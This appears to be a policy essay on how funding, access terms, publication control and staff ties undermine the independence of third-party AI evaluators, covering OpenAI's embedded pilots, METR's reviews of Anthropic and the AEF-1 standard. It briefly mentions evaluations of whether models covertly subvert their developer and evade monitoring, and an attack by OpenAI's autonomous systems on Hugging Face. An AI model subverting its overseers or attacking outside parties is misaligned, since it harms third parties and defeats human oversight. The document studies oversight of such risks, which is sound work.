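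Transluce also agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining its internal alignment evaluations, starting in early December 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff can be paid, but OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace. Covering the computing seems reasonable, since it would be odd to charge a nonprofit for what it needs to inspect the company.

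Apollo Research's products for monitoring coding agents give it another source of income, which could let it survive the loss of an evaluation client. But its monitoring customers use agents made by the developers it evaluates, and it needs its products to keep working with those agents. It would also benefit commercially from findings that agents need close monitoring. Any resulting bias would be against the developers, so it raises less concern about capture, but it could still make Apollo's reports less accurate.

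Anthropic has chosen to pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money but said that neither was available yet.

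Accenture is so large that the fee may not matter much to it. Even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's services, that would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small nonprofit receiving a tenth of that sum would be far more dependent on the money. But Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Accenture makes money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A damning report on Claude could be awkward for that business even if nobody at Anthropic complained.

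A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture could pass that test if it counted only the share of Accenture's revenue that comes from Anthropic, which suggests that the test should also cover other business between the two companies.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

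A developer can also pay for the test that an evaluator uses. The research institute Epoch AI describes its role in *Support us* as informing the public with "trustworthy data and evidence about AI". In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of them, but on 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

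Few people outside the two organisations knew that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper around the time OpenAI announced o3. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

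OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's earlier result came from a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

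Epoch responded by explaining the arrangement publicly. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch said it would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI, to compare a model's results on those with its results on the rest. It also promised to tell future contributors from the start who was funding a project and who would have access to their work. When OpenAI funded a harder set of problems later in 2025, Epoch disclosed this and kept 20 of the problems to itself.

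These changes seem sensible, and withholding solutions is a stronger safeguard than a promise not to train on them. But Epoch still took OpenAI's money, and OpenAI saw most of the problems. Competing developers had no such access, so OpenAI had an advantage in knowing what the test was like, even if it acted honestly.

### Who would run a common pool

If every developer paid into a common fund, none of them could reward or punish a particular evaluator by changing its fee. Current bills, including the FRONTIER Act, mostly leave developers to pay their evaluators directly.

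*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. The fund would both choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

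If six developers each contributed only $10 million a year, the charge would raise $60 million, more than twice the $25 million a year estimated earlier for three risk evaluations at each of them. But capital spending is a poor basis for the charge. Some developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so they would pay less than a developer that builds its own data centres to train a similar model. It would be fairer to base the charge on total spending on computing.

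A voluntary fund would also depend on its largest contributors. Suppose one company pays $50 million and five others pay $10 million each. The largest provides half the money, and if it leaves, every evaluator's budget could fall by half. The company can't cut only a strict evaluator's funding, which is an improvement on paying evaluators directly. But it can threaten to leave, and the people running the fund may respond by avoiding evaluators who annoy the company.

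A compulsory charge would remove this threat. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set a precedent in American accounting by requiring listed companies to fund the board that inspects their auditors, with larger companies paying more. The companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so this is a precedent only for collecting the money. Developers could lobby to lower the charge, but only through legislation or a regulator, where their opponents could object.

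Choosing the evaluators is harder than collecting the money. Koivula and Tlaie want industry, academics and nonprofits to help decide who qualifies and which methods to approve. Developers could use that role to argue for requirements that a troublesome evaluator can't meet. Established evaluators could do the same to keep out new ones, particularly if some of the nonprofits advising the fund also receive its money.

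A captured fund could do more damage than a captured evaluator. When developers hire evaluators separately, a strict evaluator that loses one client may keep another. If a single fund pays for all evaluations, the fund can put that evaluator out of business with one decision. Evaluators would then compete to please the fund, which is an improvement only if the fund wants accurate reports.

The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence about this risk. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves and assigned the auditors, and they wanted accurate readings because their study depended on them. The plants could not influence the pool's budget and had no reason to expect it to last. A permanent fund would deal with the same few developers every year, and its staff might hope to work for them.

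Assigning qualified evaluators at random would leave fewer of the fund's decisions open to influence, and publishing the reasons for excluding an evaluator would make favouritism easier to spot. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating evaluators who work with a single company and giving them a protected way to report interference. Two funds with separate boards might be safer than one, since an evaluator that lost funding from one could apply to the other, though both would still rely on the same companies for money.

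Koivula and Tlaie take encouragement from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This shows that companies will sometimes pay for shared inspections before the law requires it. But a boiler explosion mostly hurts the owner's workers and property, and an association that insures boilers loses money when its inspectors miss a fault. A fund for AI evaluation wouldn't lose anything when an evaluator was wrong.

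### The American plan to assign rating agencies

The United States came close to creating an allocator of this kind after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a new board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would have chosen the agency for each structured product's initial rating. The board could have used a lottery or rotation, or taken agencies' past accuracy into account, but it couldn't have considered which agency the issuer preferred. The issuer would still have paid for the initial rating and could have bought more from agencies of its choice, but investors would always have had one rating from an agency the issuer hadn't chosen.

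Senate and House negotiators dropped the proposal. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the matter and then set up the board unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff did not endorse the board in their December 2012 report. They recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. In 2014 the SEC adopted other rules for rating agencies, covering conflicts of interest and disclosure, and continued to let issuers choose which agency rated them.

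The rating industry had opposed the plan, but some of the objections were serious. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work might have less reason to do it well. Investors might assume an assigned rating had the government's approval and check less themselves. To reward accuracy, the board would need a way to measure it, and a rating can take years to prove right or wrong. The board's members could also have conflicts of interest. All these objections apply to a fund for AI evaluation, and the problem of measuring accuracy would be worse, since the SEC could at least count defaults.

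The delay probably mattered as much as the arguments. Congress gave an agency several years to decide, and in that time public anger about the crisis faded while the rating agencies kept following the issue closely. Legislators who want a pooled fund for AI evaluators would do better to create it in the law itself.

Franken's amendment also gave investors a majority of the board's seats, because they lose money when ratings are too generous. AI has no equally obvious group to put in charge. Business customers care about reliability, but the general public is most exposed to a catastrophe and would need officials or civil society groups to represent it.

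## Who controls access and publication

A developer can influence an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it decides which evaluators get access, what they see, what they may publish and whether they get access again.

The earlier condition for profitable leniency, *f* > *pV*, can be extended to access with a small change. Let *A* be the value to the evaluator of keeping its access, and *q* the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance of losing it. The evaluator has an incentive to soften the report when *qA* > *pV*. Suppose an evaluator would give up $10 million to keep working with a developer, and thinks a harsh report makes exclusion 30 percentage points more likely. Honesty then has an expected cost of $3 million, even though no money changes hands. The cost would be lower if the evaluator had other developers to study, or if its contract guaranteed access for another evaluation.

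### What the companies promised

Outside testers have often seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let some of them test earlier versions. But Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider can't tell from a model's answers whether the company monitors every internal use of it or what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm.

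In September 2026 several developers promised outsiders more access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had already said it would set up such a programme, and details had emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, which welcomed similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

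"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, since a new recruit and a head of research have very different access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment, but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if nobody acts on their findings.

OpenAI has also made commitments under the White House Accord. When it announced its embedded assessments in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of employee-level access, and worries that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise.

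OpenAI had already set out on 22 September what it wanted from outsiders. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a process in which assessors would examine "safety claims", specific assertions that evidence can test, and "safety cases", which combine such claims to argue that the company is managing a risk adequately. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

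Checking claims is a sensible way to organise the work, but it lets the developer choose the question. A claim that a model behaved well in one set of tests could be true but nearly useless. OpenAI's document partly guards against this by also inviting assessors to challenge the company's assumptions and look for risks it has missed, though whether they can do so depends on their access.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

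OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, includes protocols on scope, on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. The four evaluators have quite different jobs:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, records and employees |
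| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected evaluations |

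Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but a project meant mainly for OpenAI's own staff gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI.

How a developer chooses what to show an evaluator matters as much as how much it shows. Suppose one of ten training runs has a serious problem. An evaluator shown one run at random has a 10% chance of seeing that run, but a developer that knows which run it is can reduce the chance to zero by showing another. METR's pilot leaves less room for this because OpenAI picked the run by its size and METR sets its own priorities within it.

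Transluce has less freedom. It can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so any refusal will at least be public. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is clearly necessary for people who will handle unreleased models, but a developer could also use it to keep out a known critic.

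Access to employees is a harder problem because they often have the most useful information. OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR.

According to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

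Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the logs if it had access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only that refusal.

There is a reasonable case for this rule because employees misremember things and speculate about teams they don't work in, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that informal conversation doesn't. But the rule protects OpenAI most when an employee contradicts the official account, which is when outsiders most need to hear from the employee. Managers may also learn from a request for attestation who has been talking, particularly if only a few people knew the fact.

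OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted from Apollo's two planned reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is probably weaker than it sounds. Almost everything an embedded evaluator discovers is confidential, so a developer that dislikes a finding will usually have a permitted reason to remove the evidence for it.

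Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, since the main argument for embedding evaluators is that some of the worst risks arise before release. The developers in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* were more open. They showed METR their most capable internal models, and METR wrote a public report using confidential information that the developers approved for disclosure. The developers could still withhold specific facts, but they didn't prohibit METR in advance from publishing results about a whole class of models.

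Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. If the committee is willing to overrule OpenAI's executives, this could be more useful than publication, because the committee would see the full findings and could act on them, though the public won't be able to tell whether it did.

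The best protection in these contracts is probably the evaluator's right to describe their limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. A reader who knows that the evaluator couldn't examine internal use won't mistake its silence about it for reassurance. Still, a company can easily advertise that outsiders assessed its models, and far more people will see that claim than will read the list of what the outsiders couldn't check.

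Giving developers time to fix a problem before publication is less controversial. Security researchers routinely give companies such a period because announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But if the period has no fixed end, it lets the developer control the news by delaying a finding until the model is out, which is too late to affect the release.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

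OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI intended to give (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Talks between the two are continuing, so OpenAI may still widen the scope.

The original announcement made the disagreement possible. OpenAI promised relevant data and records for the first stage, along with "selected" models and training checkpoints that it would choose itself. But Apollo is supposed to assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It can't assess that claim from part of one model's training, however good its methods are. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims.

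Faisal reports that Chen also expressed disappointment that Apollo had tried to sway OpenAI's decisions during their talks. Apollo has the right to explain the limits on its work, but it needs OpenAI to agree to the next stage. A less confident evaluator, or one with no other clients, might have kept quiet until the talks were over.

Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, had criticized the pilots more broadly in November. She told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

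OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for testing its safety claims.

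Starting with limited access is reasonable, since a team of six couldn't read everything at OpenAI in four months, and internal messages contain much that is private and irrelevant to safety. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the terms, also thinks people should be glad that OpenAI brought in credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to. But none of this explains why OpenAI should choose which employees an evaluator can talk to, since an evaluator with too much material can decide for itself what to skip.

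OpenAI also has an interest in the pilots looking credible. As Faisal explains, it has resisted government-led oversight on the grounds that the government lacks the necessary expertise, and has offered third-party assessment as the alternative. OpenAI's interest gives Apollo some bargaining power, but only if Apollo is willing to say publicly that the pilots aren't credible.

### A critical verdict on Anthropic

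METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can have deep access and still publish criticism. On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

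METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. This is uncomfortable for Anthropic because the main reason for METR's agreement will weaken as models become more capable.

The review also shows how much control of publication can matter. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and after seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but they could not check the omitted examples.

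The relationship evidently survived, since METR published another assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and NPR reports that it raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI. Some of that work was presumably under way before the October review appeared, so the new assessment is weak evidence of what would happen after several bad reviews in a row.

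One critical review can't rule out subtler influence. METR agreed with Anthropic's headline claim, and outsiders can't know whether it would have stated its doubts more strongly about a company it never needed to visit again. Anthropic also stood to gain from tolerating the criticism, because it was promoting embedded evaluation as a model for the industry. But a thoroughly captured evaluator wouldn't have written this review. METR probably found it easier to write because it refused fees and worked with several developers.

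### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

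The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

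The public evidence isn't enough to establish who is right. A company is entitled to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and staff can mishandle secrets while raising a legitimate concern with a legitimate evaluator. The case therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes people for helping METR. But OpenAI's employees can't tell who is right either. Many will have noticed that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator, and some will now say less than the rules allow as a result.

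This makes the approved list in Apollo's pilot look a little better than its critics suggest. Employees on the list have clear permission to talk, which protects them if they would otherwise have to guess what they may say. The list doesn't help an employee who has seen a problem but isn't on it. A better rule might let any employee speak to an embedded evaluator about safety, list the few subjects that are off limits, and forbid managers from asking who said what.

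### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers can also control publication by running many tests and revealing only the best result. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers often cite when they launch a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release, then publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

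Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck in the voting spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level. With three versions, it would be about 8 points above. Shopping among honest evaluators has the same effect, but here the developer needs only one evaluator and many attempts. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which received scores 17 points apart.

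They also found that the leading companies got far more data from the site. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all its data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. In one experiment, training on such data improved a model's results by up to 112% in relative terms, although this was on a related automated test, not the ranking itself.

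LMArena, the organisation behind the site, rejected much of this. Its co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. LMArena said that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that the site wasn't unfair just because one company chose to submit more than others. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because nobody could try them.

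Part of this defence is convincing. The 27 versions were presumably not equally good, and choosing the one that users like best is an ordinary way to develop a product. The effect of luck on a released model's score should also shrink as the model collects new votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the ranking, so they had a stake in the outcome too. But offering the same rule to everyone doesn't make the scores accurate, and richer companies can make better use of it. Readers need to know whether a score came from one attempt or 27.

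The launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 had already embarrassed both Meta and LMArena. The version that ranked second on LMArena's site was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released ranked much lower. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site limit private versions to about three per developer and stop letting developers withdraw scores. A similar rule for frontier evaluations could require evaluators to publicly register each assessment at the start, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that outsiders would notice when a report never appeared. OpenAI's pilots partly achieve this, because OpenAI and the evaluators announced them in advance.

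### Matching confidence to access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to make access part of an audit's verdict. The levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification, and auditors see more confidential information at each one. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

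If every report had to state its level, a developer that restricted access would get a weaker endorsement. At present, it can often restrict access and still get a strong one. The levels would also help readers compare evaluators. A reassuring report at the first level and a worrying one at the second might not contradict each other, since the second evaluator could have seen something that the developer never showed the first.

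OpenAI's pilots are hard to place on the scale. METR's access to records from a single training run is unusually deep, but a level that describes confidence in a whole company shouldn't rise just because outsiders closely examined one small part of it. For example, Apollo might be able to assess whether that part of training rewarded subversion and still know almost nothing about how OpenAI uses the finished model. A separate level for each claim would be more accurate than one for the whole company, but harder to explain.

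An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may overstate its access when the level is assigned, and the developer will want the highest level it can get. A published checklist of what the evaluator saw would be harder to inflate than a single number. Even then, the levels help only if customers, insurers or the law reward higher ones.

### Minimum terms for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for much more than OpenAI has given. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. This standard is more useful than "employee-like" access because it ties access to the job. The signatories also want evaluators to have candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that brings OpenAI into some of those conversations first.

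The letter allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of any "non-public information", a much broader category, and excludes results on internal-only models. The pilots come closer to the letter in other respects. OpenAI brought in several evaluators with different expertise, at least two of them can describe their terms publicly, and Transluce has direct access to a board committee.

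The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. It would be harder to prevent a developer from quietly deciding not to invite an evaluator back, since the developer can always say it wanted different expertise. Longer contracts would help, as would requiring developers to publish their reasons for ending one early. If a second visit were guaranteed, *q* in the condition for softening a report would fall close to zero until that visit was over.

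Evaluators have so far accepted less than the letter demands. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce signed it in a personal capacity in September, and two months later Transluce agreed to terms that it openly described as limited. This was probably the right decision for Transluce, which hopes to do a fuller assessment of OpenAI in early 2027 and will learn something in the meantime. But every other evaluator faces the same choice. If one refuses to work under a list of approved employees, OpenAI can offer the place to another that will accept the list, and still have an outside assessment to show the public.

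Competition for access tends to weaken the terms evaluators get, even when none of them would soften a finding. An evaluator that insists on broad access can lose its place to an equally honest but less demanding one, and the public then gets an honest report on a narrower question. Paying evaluators from a common pool wouldn't solve this, because the developer would still decide who gets access.

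If all the credible evaluators refused to work below a shared minimum standard, a developer would have to meet it or go without a credible evaluation. The Forum has written such a standard, AEF-1, and METR and Transluce have begun to use it. For now it is mostly a form of disclosure. Transluce will use it to document the conditions at OpenAI, whether or not they meet the minimum.

To make it a real minimum, evaluators would have to turn down access that fell short of it, which is a lot to ask of organisations that exist to study these models. They would also have to agree with their competitors on the terms they offer clients. That can raise problems under competition law, although a public standard that each evaluator adopts for itself is probably safer than a joint boycott. The minimum would also have to be low enough that developers would rather meet it than hire a less demanding consultant.

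## Owners, donors and staff with ties to developers

An evaluator that takes no fee and gets all the access it wants can still have reasons to be lenient with a developer. Its staff may have worked for the developer or hope to, its donors may hold shares in the company, and a developer may own part of the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum tried to deal with such ties in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025).

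The evaluators largely wrote this standard, AEF-1, themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and AEF-1's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance. METR staff also contributed. The evaluators' role in writing the rules is a reason to check where they are loose, though young professions often write their own rules because few outsiders know the work. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

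The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has been its most detailed critic. In November 2026 he argued that the Forum's members were too closely tied to AI companies and their investors to count as independent. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and was not reassured, and on 3 December he described its gaps in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

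### What AEF-1 requires

Much of AEF-1 concerns working conditions. As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise it, an evaluator needs at least the freedom to put its own queries to the model, enough computing power and time to explore, and control over its scope, methods and presentation of results. An evaluator could have all of this while its lead researcher was hoping for a job at the developer. The clauses that deal with ties of ownership and employment are these:

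| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer of the system has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy | Each evaluator writes its own |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | The evaluator decides what is relevant, beyond a list of set questions |
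| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it | The stake itself is allowed |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers |

Bak-Coleman is right about the employment question, because someone who left the developer last week, or will join it next week, can truthfully answer no. He is also right that clause 2.2 doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, though he acknowledges that the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's shares.

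But the general wording of clause 2.4 is much broader than the questions under it. A pending job offer from the company under assessment is plainly a potential conflict of interest, so an evaluator that didn't disclose one would breach the clause even if it answered every question correctly. However, nobody would notice the breach. A checklist is useful because it makes an evaluator either admit a tie or lie about it, and AEF-1's checklist doesn't do that for the ties Bak-Coleman describes.

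He goes too far when he writes that the standard covers up "clearly captured evaluations". A gap in a disclosure form shows what an evaluator could hide, but it doesn't show that anyone reached a conclusion the evidence didn't support.

### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best test of the employment question so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

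Bak-Coleman found in METR's own disclosures that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. In the same disclosures, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, and both statements can be true. To its credit, METR disclosed the conflict even though the checklist had no question about it, but another evaluator could have left it out and submitted an identical checklist.

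Knowing about the talks doesn't help a reader much, because it's hard to check whether they affected the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. An evaluator's hopes could influence how it interprets such evidence without anyone, including the evaluator, being aware of it.

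It isn't obvious which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might have liked the higher figure, while legislators worried about AI that builds better AI might have found it alarming. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which Anthropic can't have welcomed. The published conclusions therefore show no clear sign of favouritism.

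METR's test is stricter than AEF-1's. Under its conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in his first post, staff must write down every potential conflict and how the person with the conflict contributed to the assessment. They must then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would if the person in talks with Anthropic had helped interpret the evidence.

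Accountants have a simpler rule for this situation. Under the American profession's code, an audit team member who is discussing a job with the client must tell the firm and leave the audit until the talks end or they turn the job down. That would be hard for a team as small as METR's, since the person made up 40% of it if they were working full time. But METR could have kept them on the data analysis, which a colleague can rerun, and left the judgements to others.

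### Former employees and the journals' look-back periods

Bak-Coleman also gives two examples of past work. One is Tom Cunningham, who was a data scientist at OpenAI before joining METR in 2025. In 2026 METR credited him on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI and three other companies, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job. METR had disclosed that job in its November 2025 progress report, but few people reading a risk report will look up the staff in an older document.

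Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave towards people with mental health problems. Auditors call this a self-review threat, because someone who helped make a product may be reluctant to find fault with it. The threat seems mild here, as persuasion and mental health are different subjects, but a one-line disclosure would have let readers judge that for themselves.

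Scientific journals usually ask for such a disclosure. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the 48 months before submission. The standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers most ties from the previous 36 months. Either period would have covered Cunningham's job at OpenAI.

The journals aren't unanimous, though. Bak-Coleman writes that every conflict policy he has read has some notion of recency, but the *Nature* journals define recent employment as employment during the research project itself. Their policy is not much stricter than AEF-1 about past employment, but it is stricter about the future because it also covers anticipated employment, which would include a job offer, and any organisation that could gain or lose from the paper, which would include a competitor.

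Former employees of a developer don't always favor it. Wired reported in December 2025 that Cunningham, when he left OpenAI, sent colleagues a message complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy for the company. People often join an evaluator because they disliked what they saw at a developer. Disclosure is still useful in these cases because a grudge can also distort a report, but a rule that treats every former employee as captured would mistake many of a developer's critics for its allies.

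A former employee's remaining stake in a developer probably matters more than the fact that they worked there. Developers pay staff partly in shares, and someone who keeps them has a direct interest in the company's success. Transluce won't let anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer evaluate that developer's systems. Transluce itself holds no shares in developers.

### What happened when other overseers changed jobs

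Analysts at credit rating agencies often go to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared these analysts' ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts became more generous towards their future employers, but not towards the other companies they covered. Market measures of the hiring companies' credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

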